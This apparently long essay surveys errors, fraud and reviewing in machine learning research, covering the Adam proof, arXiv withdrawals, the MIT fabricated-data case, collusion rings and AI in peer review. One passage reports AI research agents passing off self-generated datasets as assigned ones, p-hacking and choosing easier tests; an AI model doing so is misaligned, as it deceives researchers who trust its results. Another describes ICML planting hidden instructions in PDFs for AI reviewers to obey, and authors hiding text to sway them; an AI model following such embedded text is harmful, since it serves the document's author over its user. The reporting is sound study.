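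Lawsen meant the comment on Apple's reasoning paper as a joke, and the AI model Claude Opus wrote most of it, according to The Decoder. It went viral as a serious rebuttal. In *Bluesky Thread*, Kellogg (2025) quotes an essay in which Lawsen recalls hearing from a researcher who regularly had to review conference submissions of about the same quality. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus defended Apple's work and dismissed the comment as "an error-ridden joke". The comment did contain errors, but it was right about the impossible puzzles. Someone who knew only that it was a joke could easily have rejected this valid criticism too.

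Apple's researchers revised their paper to remove River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, and added an appendix answering their critics. In the appendix, they attribute the River Crossing change to a shift in the puzzle's "dynamics" at that size, but don't acknowledge that the deleted puzzles had no solution.

The researchers kept their main conclusions, with some justification. Most models already failed River Crossing at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. On the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move usually came around move 40 of 255, long before a model could run out of space. The Decoder reported that a Spanish team repeated the study and also found that models struggled as the puzzles grew, but that the team attributed many failures to the design of the tasks and prompts. Public discussion quickly corrected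 a plain mistake but did not settle what the failures meant.

### The proof behind Adam

Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published the optimiser Adam in 2015, and it became one of the most widely used methods for training neural networks. Their paper included a proof about a simplified setting. At each step t, the method picks a point x_t and only then learns the cost f_t of that choice. Its regret after T steps is the extra cost compared with always using x*, the best single point in hindsight:

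R(T) = Σ [f_t(x_t) − f_t(x*)]

Kingma and Ba claimed to prove that Adam's average regret, R(T)/T, shrinks to zero when the costs are convex, or bowl-shaped.

Several people found mistakes in the convergence proof for the Adam optimizer. *An improvement of the convergence proof of the ADAM-Optimizer* (2018) reports that Josef Goppold and Sebastian Bock independently discovered some in their master's theses. *On a Conjecture Regarding the Adam Optimizer* (Akrout and Tweed, 2021) reports that Rubio also found mistakes. Bock and colleagues repaired most of the proof but had to leave one statement as a conjecture.

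A broken proof doesn't make a theorem false. Reddi and colleagues showed in 2018 that this one was in trouble, by constructing simple problems on which Adam fails. One of their examples restricts x to values between −1 and 1. The cost is 1010x on the first of every 101 steps and −10x on the other 100. Over a full cycle the costs add up to

1010x − 100 × 10x = 10x

so the best choice is x = −1. Adam, however, divides each step by a running average of the size of recent gradients (the slopes of the cost). If that average keeps almost no memory of earlier steps, a gradient of 1010 and a gradient of 10 produce moves of roughly the same length. Adam then makes one move towards −1 and 100 moves towards 1, and ends up at the worst possible point.

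*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019), the arXiv version of Reddi and colleagues' paper, also introduces a modified optimiser called AMSGrad, which divides by the largest value the running average has reached. After one huge gradient, later steps stay small and in proportion to their gradients, so the method moves in the right direction overall. The conference version won one of the three best-paper awards at ICLR 2018, according to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022). A conference committee thus recognised and publicised the correction three years after the original Adam paper appeared.

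The award-winning correction also had a faulty proof. In *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, Phuong and Phong (2019) found that Reddi and colleagues had replaced a changing factor in a sum with its largest possible value. That gives a valid upper limit if every term in the sum is positive, but some can be negative. When Phuong and Phong checked this with Reddi and colleagues' own example, the first term came to about 0.00126 and the second to −0.00088.

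The same error appears in Kingma and Ba's original proof, in the partial repair by Bock and colleagues, and in two other papers. Several groups had worked on closely related arguments, some specifically looking for errors, and all had missed it. The simple formula for 500 readers doesn't account for errors that many readers miss for the same reason.

Phuong and Phong posted their paper on 7 April 2019, and Reddi and colleagues released a revised proof 12 days later. Kingma and Ba last updated their arXiv paper in January 2017, before the counterexample, so anyone who reads only that paper still sees the old proof. The conjecture left over from 2018 was still open in 2021, when Akrout and Tweed proved a modified statement that can replace it in most analyses.

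This did little to change how people train neural networks. According to *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026), Adam still seems to be more widely used than AMSGrad. The 2018 result is that for any fixed settings of Adam, a problem can be chosen on which it fails. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) shows that the original method converges if the settings are instead chosen to suit the problem.

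This also helps explain why a faulty proof remained in such a popular paper for so long. Thousands of people tested Adam every day by training networks with it, and it worked. Very few needed the theorem, so few read its proof closely.

### A formula in alignment research

A widely used formula in research on aligning AI systems with human preferences went uncorrected for more than three years. It comes from "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback", an influential 2020 OpenAI paper, and concerns best-of-n. In this method, a language model writes n answers, and a second model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, picks the best one.

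Researchers want to know how far this selection moves the answers from what the model would normally write. They measure the distance with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The OpenAI paper used

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can't always be right. If a model gives the same answer every time, picking the best of four changes nothing, so the true distance is zero, but the formula gives log 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64. It is exact only when there is no chance of a tie among the n answers. In 2024, Beirami and colleagues and, separately, Mroueh showed that the formula gives an upper limit on the distance.

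Correcting the formula did not by itself correct the papers that had already used it to study reward overoptimisation, in which a model's answers get higher and higher scores from a second model while people like them less. Schaeffer and colleagues, who describe the case, knew of nobody who had recalculated those results. The errors may be small, since long answers rarely repeat word for word and the original formula is then nearly exact.

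### How often authors withdraw papers

Famous corrections are a biased sample because they exclude errors that were never found. arXiv's withdrawal records give a broader picture. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected them in WithdrarXiv, a dataset of more than 14,000 papers withdrawn up to September 2024, and used a language model to sort the accompanying comments by reason for withdrawal. The model's labels closely matched human labels on a sample of 1,620 comments.

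| Stated reason | Withdrawals |
|---|---|
| Critical error in the facts, methods or proofs | 6,018 |
| Incomplete work | 3,143 |
| Absorbed into another publication | 2,843 |
| Plagiarism | 136 |
| Breach of arXiv policy | 134 |

Critical errors make up about 40% of the total. For example, one author withdrew a paper after finding that an integral converged, contrary to the paper's claim.

arXiv held about 2.5 million papers at the time, so authors or moderators had withdrawn roughly 0.6% of them. The rate was 1.3% in machine learning and 1.5% in computer vision, compared with 4.7% in combinatorics and 8.0% in differential geometry. Mathematicians aren't necessarily more careless. A broken proof can leave a mathematics paper with nothing to report, while a machine learning paper with one faulty experiment usually has several others.

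If critical errors account for the same 40% of withdrawals in machine learning, about 0.5% of the field's preprints have been withdrawn for that reason. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged a possibly substantive mistake in roughly a quarter to a third of published papers. The two figures should differ, because the checker used a much broader definition of error and authors can fix many mistakes by posting a new version. Even so, withdrawal probably removes only a small part of the serious errors.

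The records reveal little about how people found the errors. An author may have spotted the mistake alone or learned of it from a reader or a conference reviewer. Many comments mention only "some mistakes". *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* kept 1,225 usable cases after removing vague comments, duplicates and errors that a reader could not have detected. Xi and colleagues add that a withdrawn preprint may contain errors besides the one its authors admit to, and that comments on PubPeer, a website for criticising published papers, can rest on misunderstandings.

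arXiv papers are withdrawn at a rate of about 56 per 10,000, and publishers usually retract papers much less often. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) found 3.97 retractions per 10,000 publications at Elsevier and 5.65 at the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major publisher of computer science conference papers. Hindawi was an extreme exception at 320. A single incident accounted for 98.3% of ACM's 354 retractions, and without it ACM's rate would be about 0.1 per 10,000. ACM first retracted a paper in 2020 and describes its threshold for doing so as "extremely high".

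Factual and methodological errors dominate arXiv's withdrawals but not journal retractions. Vedran Katavić, who studies retractions, told Nature that peer review generally removes such errors before publication, according to the magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. Peer review must explain some of the difference, but tests with planted errors suggest that reviewers miss too many for it to be the main reason. Withdrawing a preprint is also much easier, since the author fills in a form and gives a reason, while a retraction can require an investigation and looks bad for everyone involved.

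Deliberate replication can find problems that authors never report. In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues re-evaluated at least 16 prominent papers, some of them six years old, in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error. Many of the methods did not deliver the claimed improvements over earlier ones. The team chose high-profile papers in one area, so the results don't give an error rate for the whole field, but they do show that researchers can build for years on results that nobody has compared properly.

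### A conference track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to open a "Refutations and Critiques" track for peer-reviewed papers that challenge earlier work. They doubt better reviewing could make this track unnecessary. Reviewers are unpaid, overstretched and have only a few weeks, and finding and demonstrating a deep flaw often takes longer.

Their proposal covers failed replications and also results that are reproducible but misleading. For example, several papers predicted that generative models would rapidly get worse as the internet filled with AI-written text. The predictions assumed that each new model would learn only from the previous model's output. Later experiments mixed real and generated data, as developers would in practice, and found little or no decline.

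A submission to the track would have to address a central claim, supply evidence that reviewers can check, and avoid attacking the people behind the research. Reviewers would give more weight to criticism of influential papers and reject complaints about minor details. The criticized authors could respond, and the conference would link the refutation to the original paper, as journals do with corrections. Double-blind review might be impossible if the evidence included a public exchange between the critic and the authors.

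One objection is that the main tracks already accept critical papers. Agarwal and colleagues' re-evaluation and Reddi and colleagues' correction of Adam both won awards. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that critical papers face a harder review, because many reviewers don't care about the work being criticised and a few have ties to it. They mention a researcher who chose TMLR because it invites reproducibility studies and still had to argue forcefully against indifferent reviewers. Reddi and colleagues probably also benefited from having a new optimiser to offer, since a committee looking for novelty is less attracted to a paper that only shows an old result to be wrong.

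Critics could also use the track to harass rivals or collect easy publications. The proposed standards and the right of reply are meant to prevent this, but they work only if area chairs are willing to enforce them.

The hardest problem is that refutations can be wrong too. Critics of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", a method for making image classifiers harder to fool, first claimed that it wasn't robust, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that refutations would need especially rigorous review. Ordinary reviewers often miss serious errors, so stricter review alone isn't very reassuring. The right of reply may be a better safeguard, because the people a refutation criticises have the most reason to look for mistakes in it.

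Critical work has gained at least one new route to a conference audience since the proposal appeared. TMLR awards a certificate to reproducibility studies, and NeurIPS gave some TMLR articles a place at its 2026 meeting, so a replication published in TMLR could in principle be presented to the same people who saw the original. This makes the critic more visible but doesn't attach the criticism to the original paper, and attaching it is the part of the proposal most likely to help later readers.

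### Venues that combine both filters

ICLR comes closest to combining committee review with open discussion, because public comments appear while the reviewers are still debating a paper and can affect the decision. Schaeffer and colleagues say the comments often carry little weight in practice. Schaeffer posted a comment arguing that an ICLR 2025 submission had left out contradictory evidence. The area chair recommended rejection, but someone higher up overruled the area chair, and ICLR selected the paper for a spotlight. This is one side's account of one case, and it doesn't show how often comments change decisions.

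The schedule limits what commenters can check. For the 2027 conference, ICLR closed the discussion less than two weeks after releasing the reviews, so a reader who needs a month to repeat an experiment will finish too late. The page stays online, but nobody has to answer after the discussion closes.

Outside readers are under less pressure at TMLR because it reviews papers year-round. The journal puts evidence ahead of novelty, so a reader who finds a gap in a paper's evidence is raising the issue that the decision depends on. At a conference that also judges novelty and importance, reviewers weigh the same objection against those criteria.

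STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying a more radical design for 2027, with public submissions that carry their authors' names. The program committee explains in "STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies" (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may therefore submit at most five papers, and every paper needs a video of an author explaining the work. The public list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026.

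This arrangement suits theory, since a proof contains everything a reader needs to check it. Named authors also have a reason to look for mistakes before they submit, because readers will be able to see a broken proof whether or not the committee accepts the paper. The drawback is that reviewers can see the authors' names too, and experiments elsewhere suggest that this helps famous authors. The public will probably also pay more attention to famous authors, leaving the committee as the only close readers of many papers by unknown ones.

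## Fabricated results and dishonest reviewers

Readers corrected the Apple puzzles and the Adam proof because both papers contained errors they could find. A paper built on invented data may contain no such errors. Its tables can add up and its conclusions can follow from them, and the only false statement may be that somebody ran the experiment. Reviewers and readers take that statement on trust. Few of them rerun experiments, which can require private data or more computing power than they have.

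A large audience helps less against fraud than against honest mistakes. Anyone can check whether a reference exists, but almost nobody can tell from the paper alone that a dataset was invented if the data are consistent. Exposing it takes a reader who knows something about the subject that the author failed to account for.

### The materials discovery paper

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a second-year doctoral student at MIT, posted "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation" on arXiv. It is an economics paper about AI, but it spread the way popular machine learning preprints do. It described a large, unnamed American company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists who design new materials. According to the paper, the scientists discovered more materials and filed more patents, and most of the benefit went to those who were already the most successful.

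Two of MIT's best-known economists praised the paper. According to The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize, called it "fantastic", and David Autor said "I was floored". *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered it, and a witness cited it in testimony to Congress within weeks.

The doubts that led to an investigation came by private email. Dugan and Lahart reconstructed the events in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (Wall Street Journal, November 2025). Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, thought the tool sounded too good for the date the company had supposedly introduced it. He knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, Corning and 3M, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret. On 5 January 2025 he wrote to Autor and Acemoglu,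 questioning the paper's "academic integrity". They investigated and took the case to MIT's discipline committee in February.

On 16 May MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at MIT. MIT believed that only authors could ask arXiv to withdraw a paper, and it had told him to do so. When he did not, MIT asked arXiv directly to mark the paper as withdrawn.

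Privacy law prevents MIT from publishing what its committee found, so some details remain uncertain. Toner-Rodgers told other students that he had used real company data and faked only the agreement that allowed him to use it. But Corning and 3M told the Journal that they had not run the experiment or given him data. Dugan and Lahart write that he appears to have invented the entire study.

Public discussion was only partly responsible for exposing the paper. Elkan could read it because it was public, and he knew things about the industry that an economics journal's reviewers might not have known. But in the six months after the paper appeared, public attention mostly spread its claims. The BS Detector set out the warning signs on the day MIT disowned the paper.

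Handling the matter privately also left most readers with no reason to distrust the paper during the 131 days between Elkan's email and MIT's statement. Toner-Rodgers presented the paper at a materials science workshop on 5 March. On 27 March the Congressional Research Service, which briefs American legislators, published a report on AI and work. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists that report among its sources. MIT had good reason to investigate first, because a public accusation in January might have ruined an innocent student. arXiv has no routine way to warn readers that an investigation is under way.

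Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper to *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading economics journal, which had not yet decided whether to publish it. *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the paper was "apparently" at the stage where a journal asks for revisions before deciding. If so, reviewers had raised objections, but the editors had not rejected it. Journals normally keep reviewers' reports confidential, so outsiders don't know whether anyone had questioned the data. The editors might still have asked for the data later.

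Closer contact with the author had not been enough either. Autor and Acemoglu could question Toner-Rodgers in person, which no anonymous reviewer can do. The Journal also found odd changes between his drafts. In the April 2024 draft, the scientists worked in 421 teams, and in the September draft they worked in 221. The share of ideas that came from AI fell from "more than three-quarters" to 57%. Early drafts often contain mistakes, so these changes are not proof of fraud, but they would have justified asking to see the data. Readers on arXiv could not have noticed the changes, because both drafts predate the first version posted there.

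### Invented data elsewhere

Leading journals can accept papers that contain false evidence. In 2019, *American Economic Review* published a paper about a programme in Italy after the Second World War. The journal retracted it after a specialist in typefaces noticed modern lettering in images supposedly from the mid-20th century, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal’s investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026). The lettering is evidence that the images are not what the paper presented them as, but it doesn't show who made them. The paper stood for about seven years, compared with six months for the MIT preprint. Two cases can't show whether journal publication or preprint discussion exposes false evidence faster, and the preprint was probably exposed sooner because it was famous.

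Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah tested Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine learning research and write papers with little human help. Shah presented the results in the 2025 tutorial by Khuong and colleagues. Both systems generated their own datasets but reported the results as if they came from the assigned ones. Both practiced p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting the ones that look best. AI Scientist v2 also tended to select easier tests.

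This fabrication involves no human fraudster, and it may fool an honest researcher who puts their name on the output. According to the same tutorial, a main ACL conference and several ICLR workshops have accepted papers by AI systems. Reviewers therefore already have to judge such work, though the accepted papers didn't necessarily contain invented data.

### Reviewers who trade favours

Some reviewers are dishonest too. In a collusion ring, researchers secretly arrange to review one another's papers and recommend acceptance. Three computer science conferences in 2019 found evidence of such rings, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’*. Michael Littman, the computer scientist who publicised the problem, said many people then contacted him with similar stories from other parts of the field. Nobody knows how common the rings are,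 though NeurIPS attributes deceptive bidding in past years to "a small number of reviewers".

One dishonest review can matter a great deal when a paper has few reviewers. On the NeurIPS scale of 1 to 6, suppose three honest reviewers would each give a paper a 3, just below the acceptance threshold. If an author's friend replaces one of them and gives it a 6, the average rises to 4, just above the threshold. With eight reviewers, it would rise only to 3.4. An area chair may discount an outlying score, but honest reviewers disagree so often that a single high score is not unusual, which makes collusion hard to detect.

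A reviewer can also cheat alone by marking down competitors. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people did this when their own work was competing. The temptation should be weaker at a very large conference. Getting one rival paper rejected at NeurIPS 2025 would have freed one of 5,290 places, and that place would probably not have gone to the reviewer's own paper. A favourable review from a friend, by contrast, helps the reviewer's paper directly.

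Jecmen and colleagues tested whether a conference could detect a collusion ring from its records of who wrote each paper and who bid to review it. They added simulated rings to real bids from a 2021 AI conference with 526 papers, and to artificial bids on 2,446 papers designed to resemble NeurIPS 2016. They then ran several fraud-detection programs, including some that had worked well in other settings.

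The programs did poorly. For one kind of ten-person ring, the best program's list of suspects overlapped with the true members by only 31% on average, measured as shared names divided by all names on either list. If the program also named ten people, only about five of them would be members of the ring, and the rest would be innocent. Simulated colluders who escaped detection still reviewed up to 30% of the papers by other members of their ring.

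The rings were simulated because conferences have no reliable record of how real colluders behave, so the detection rate for actual rings could be higher or lower. Programs that also used reviewers' publication records might do better. But a conference that punished people on this evidence alone would punish many who had done nothing wrong.

### False identities

Some dishonest researchers have posed as other people to review their own papers. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes investigations by OpenReview staff at several AI conferences in 2024 and 2025. The staff found 94 profiles of reviewers or more senior committee members that used false identities. All 94 had a verified email address, and 92 of the addresses belonged to reputable universities.

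For comparison, NeurIPS alone had 20,518 reviewers in 2025. The 94 profiles are only those that staff caught, and there may be more. Some researchers had created several, so the profiles may belong to fewer than 94 people.

The usual check on a new reviewer, a verified email address, therefore shows only that someone controls the account. As these cases show, that person may not be the one named on the profile. According to the 2026 NeurIPS handbook, OpenReview still automatically activates new profiles that have an institutional address, while others wait up to two weeks for a moderator.

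A false identity or a secret agreement is useful only if the dishonest reviewer gets the right paper. Conferences have long known that people can abuse bidding. Shah, Janet Hsieh and Aditi Raghunathan showed that people can also manipulate the text-matching software, which many had assumed was safe. In 58% of their attempts, they moved a chosen reviewer from 1,001st place in the software's ranking for a paper into the top three.

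### What conferences have changed

Conferences first tried to make dishonest assignments harder to obtain. In 2021 AAAI stopped assigning pairs of reviewers to each other's papers and added a rule about the countries of the reviewers on each paper. Other venues have made the assignment partly random. If no reviewer has more than a 50% chance of being assigned a particular paper, a reviewer who tries to get a friend's paper will fail at least half the time.

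CVPR and ACL Rolling Review dropped bidding. This removes one route for cheating but makes assignments depend more on the software that compares texts. OpenReview has since adopted changes that make this software harder to manipulate, and several conferences use them. Most of these defences have a drawback, because honest bids show what a reviewer understands and wants to read. A conference that ignores bids or assigns papers partly at random will sometimes give a paper to a less suitable reviewer.

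Penalties have become harsher too. NeurIPS can remove colluders from the reviewing system, reject all their current submissions, and inform their employers and other conferences. The accused may reply, but the program chairs make the final decision and have little time to do so. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* bans collusion, fake identities and fabricated data. ICML also keeps a list of people who have broken its rules, and may share it with other conferences and journals that ask.

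For 2026, ICML extended the punishment to co-authors. Its program chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, warn in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that collusion on one paper may lead to the rejection of every submission by any of its authors. The same applies to other abuses, such as hiding text in a paper to sway AI reviewers. If the head of a laboratory has twenty submissions, each with a different student, and one student colludes, ICML could reject all twenty, even if the head knew nothing about it.

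This penalty gives senior researchers a strong reason to supervise their groups, and they can notice misconduct more easily than a program chair with thousands of papers. It also puts nineteen innocent students at risk. The penalty is easier to defend when investigators have direct evidence, such as messages between the colluders, than when they have only a suspicious pattern of bids.

### When reviewers' names leaked

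Hiding reviewers' names makes collusion harder for outsiders to spot. Anyone can read an ICLR review, but nobody outside the conference can see that the reviewer is a friend of the paper's authors. Publishing the names would help, but an accident in 2025 showed the harm this might do.

On 27 November 2025, ICLR learned of a bug in OpenReview that exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but people had already copied the details of more than 10,000 submissions, 45% of the conference's total, and were circulating them. One person posted comments on 600 papers that named their reviewers. Some authors and reviewers attempted to collude. Third parties harassed reviewers, and some offered bribes.

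ICLR froze the discussion, restored every review and score to its state before the discussion, and gave each paper a new area chair. It had heard that people might have been exploiting the bug since 11 November, so it could not tell which score changes after that date were honest. The reset also erased increases that reviewers had made because a rebuttal persuaded them. The new area chairs had to read what remained of each exchange and judge how it would have ended.

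ICLR later reported that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much as they had in earlier years. This suggests that its response worked on average, though it doesn't show whether any particular author lost out. ICLR also banned community members who had colluded or made threats, and rejected their submissions. ACL Rolling Review was less exposed because its reviewers had nearly finished. It found nine papers where the leak had revealed a senior committee member's name, and decided to replace those members, according to *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025).

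The leak is good evidence that anonymity protects honest critics. It is weaker evidence about a conference that names its reviewers from the start, because they would know the risk before agreeing to serve, and some would decline or write more gently. Conferences can keep names from the public but let trained investigators see them, which is how OpenReview's staff found the 94 false profiles.

Openness has a different weakness because it rewards whatever attracts attention. An honest researcher has to report what the experiment showed, however dull, while someone who invents data can choose a striking result. Committees that value novelty give fraudsters the same advantage, but their decisions reach far fewer people than a story in a national newspaper. Toner-Rodgers went on promoting the MIT paper for at least two months after his professors began to doubt it.

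### Safeguards that help under both filters

The best safeguards give a checker something to examine besides the author's word. Most of the evidence for them comes from individual cases, not from trials that measured whether they reduced fraud.

Code is the most familiar of them in machine learning. A reviewer can run it before the decision, and anyone can run it after the authors post it with a preprint. NeurIPS encourages but does not require authors to submit code, and asks them to explain why if it can't run by itself. Since reviewers don't have to open the supplementary files, code is probably more useful in public, where a reader who wants to use a method has a reason to run it. Code would not have exposed the MIT paper, because a correct analysis program also runs on invented numbers.

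Logs show what happened during an experiment, including runs that the authors left out of the paper. A paper may name the right dataset when the log shows that the program loaded a different one. Shah therefore recommends that AI research systems submit logs and code for the whole project, and that language models help examine them, since few reviewers could read so much. Human researchers could also submit logs, though someone willing to invent results could invent a log too. Logs are more reliable if the system that ran the experiment stores them where the author can't edit them.

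Raw data helps most when someone can trace it to its source. Original material was useful in the *American Economic Review* case because a specialist could examine the images themselves. After the MIT case, economists there discussed scrutinising the raw data behind students' papers. Companies often refuse to let researchers publish their data, but an editor or supervisor could ask the company, in confidence, whether the study took place. They would have to contact the company without going through the author, since the author in the MIT case said he had faked a data-use agreement. Corning and 3M's answers to the Journal suggest that asking a company directly can reveal a lot.

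Identity verification mainly protects peer review. Shah and colleagues recommend linking each reviewer's account to papers they demonstrably wrote, asking established researchers to vouch for newcomers, and looking closely at profiles created just before a deadline. OpenReview has adopted several of these recommendations. Public profiles also help because researchers can notice an account that misuses their name or a colleague's.

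ORCID, a service that gives researchers a permanent identifying number, is only a partial solution because it doesn't verify who they are or stop them from registering twice. *New ORCID iD based author representation* reports that the ACL Anthology, an archive of language research, now marks author pages as "verified" if they use these numbers. The label is meant to distinguish people with the same name and doesn't prove who they are.

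Knowing an arXiv author's identity makes it possible to hold the author responsible, but it does not show that the results are real. Toner-Rodgers posted the materials paper under his own name, and his university could confirm that he was a student there.

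## AI systems as reviewers and error checkers

Language models can read logs, code and proofs that human reviewers don't have time to check, and researchers now use them on papers in three ways. Some reviewers ask a model to explain a difficult passage or tidy the wording of their review. Others have it write the whole review, including the score. Researchers also use models to check papers for errors, which doesn't require a review committee and so works equally well on a conference submission and on a preprint that nobody has read.

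### The ICML 2026 experiment

In 2025, ICML barred reviewers from using AI. In 2026, it offered two rules, one that kept the ban and one that allowed reviewers to use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or draft the review. Authors could insist on the ban, and did so for 29.4% of main-track papers.

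The organisers moved a randomly chosen tenth of the other 16,877 papers to the ban and left the rest under the permissive rule (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*).

| | Moved to the ban | Limited AI help allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
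| Average review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' rating of the reviews (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The acceptance rates differ by half a percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, although a true difference of two points would also fit the data. The organisers ran a second comparison among reviewers who would accept either rule, randomly assigning 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive rule. On the 940 papers that had reviews from both groups, the average scores differed by 0.002 points.

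In the first comparison, reviews written under the permissive rule were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. Adjusting for length halved the gap in ratings, and there was no gap in the second comparison. Length alone can raise a review's rating. In a 2022 experiment that Nihar Shah presents in the tutorial by Khuong and colleagues, reviews padded with useless text got an average rating of 4.29 out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the originals.

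In *How reviewers used LLMs at ICML 2026*, the program chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), call the near-zero effect "quite surprising" and say they are not sure why it occurred. The effect is an average, so AI help could have raised some papers' scores and lowered others'. The experiment also could not show whether the same papers would have been accepted under both rules. Even under identical rules, two committees would disagree about half the accepted papers.

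### What rule-breaking does to the comparison

After the conference, 1,486 reviewers and chairs answered an anonymous survey. Of the 732 reviewers who said they had been under the ban, 22.5% reported using AI anyway. Among those under the permissive rule, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, such as brainstorming criticisms or drafting part of the review. Many blamed their workload or said they had not known exactly which uses were allowed.

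The experiment therefore compares two rules, not reviewing with and without AI. If using AI changes a reviewer's score by the same amount under either rule, then

observed difference = effect of using AI × difference in the share of reviewers using it

In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive rule and 22.5% under the ban reported using AI, a difference of 69 percentage points. In a sample of reviews from the second comparison, Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, classified 64.6% of those under the permissive rule and 51.8% of those under the ban as at least partly AI-generated, a difference of only 12.8 points.

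The choice between these figures changes the largest plausible effect of AI use itself. The second comparison could rule out an average difference in scores of more than about 0.07 points. Dividing that limit by 0.69 gives 0.10 points, which is negligible, but dividing it by 0.128 gives 0.55 points, enough to decide many borderline cases on a six-point scale. Neither measure of use is reliable. Survey respondents may not admit to breaking a rule, and the organisers excluded reviewers they had caught. The detector can mistake polished human text for AI text, and it misses reviewers who used a model only to understand the paper.

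The first comparison has a further problem, because reviewers under the ban could also review papers under the permissive rule. A rough count from the conference's totals suggests they wrote about 40% of the reviews of those papers. Agarwal and colleagues argue that rule-breaking can't fully explain the near-zero effects, because the rules did change how much reviewers used AI. That seems right, but the size of any remaining effect is still uncertain. Even if every reviewer had obeyed the rules, the study would have tested only AI help with reading and wording, since both rules forbade letting a model judge the paper.

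ICML will apply the permissive rule to every paper in 2027. NeurIPS (2026) is running an experiment that should measure AI use better. It randomly assigns consenting reviewers to no AI, open-ended help from a model, or more structured help, and logs their prompts and the model's responses.

### Feedback on the review itself

AI can also help after a reviewer has drafted a review. At ICLR 2025, a system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet read randomly chosen reviews and sent the reviewers private suggestions. It looked for vague criticisms, apparent misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. The trial covered more than 20,000 reviews, and reviewers could ignore the advice.

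In the tutorial by Khuong and colleagues, Nitya Thakkar reported that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. That was about 17 percentage points more than among reviewers who received none, so roughly one in ten would have revised anyway. Those who revised adopted about two thirds of the suggestions, and human evaluators preferred the revised versions. Reviewers who received feedback were also more active in the discussion with authors.

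Acceptance rates did not change significantly, so the evidence that the feedback improved the reviews authors received is clearer than the evidence that it changed which papers were accepted. A large effect on decisions would have been surprising, because the system commented on reviews and did not judge the papers itself.

### AI-written reviews and how conferences police them

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector classified 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI for writing, so these reviews did not necessarily break a rule.

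To detect AI-written reviews, ICML hid instructions in the PDFs for a language model to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. The model would read these instructions, but a person would not see them. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work, and ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers they were responsible for, about 2% of all submissions.

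A person checked every flagged review, and ICML estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000. That accuracy limited the method to catching careless users who gave the PDF to a model and copied its answer. It flagged about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban, whereas 22.5% of surveyed reviewers admitted using AI. Word of the trap also spread early in the review period, and anyone who knew about it could avoid it.

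Detectors that judge writing style catch more offenders but also flag innocent reviewers. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often labelled human-written reviews as AI-written when a model had only polished them. At a conference with 53,000 human-written reviews, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would flag 530. ICML did not use such detectors to punish anyone. A conference can enforce a ban against a few flagrant offenders, but a rule that allows polishing and forbids drafting depends mostly on reviewers' honesty.

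### How AI reviews compare with human ones

In two recent studies, AI reviews outperformed human ones, though neither study examined machine learning papers. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. On a measure combining all three, a reviewer built on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper.

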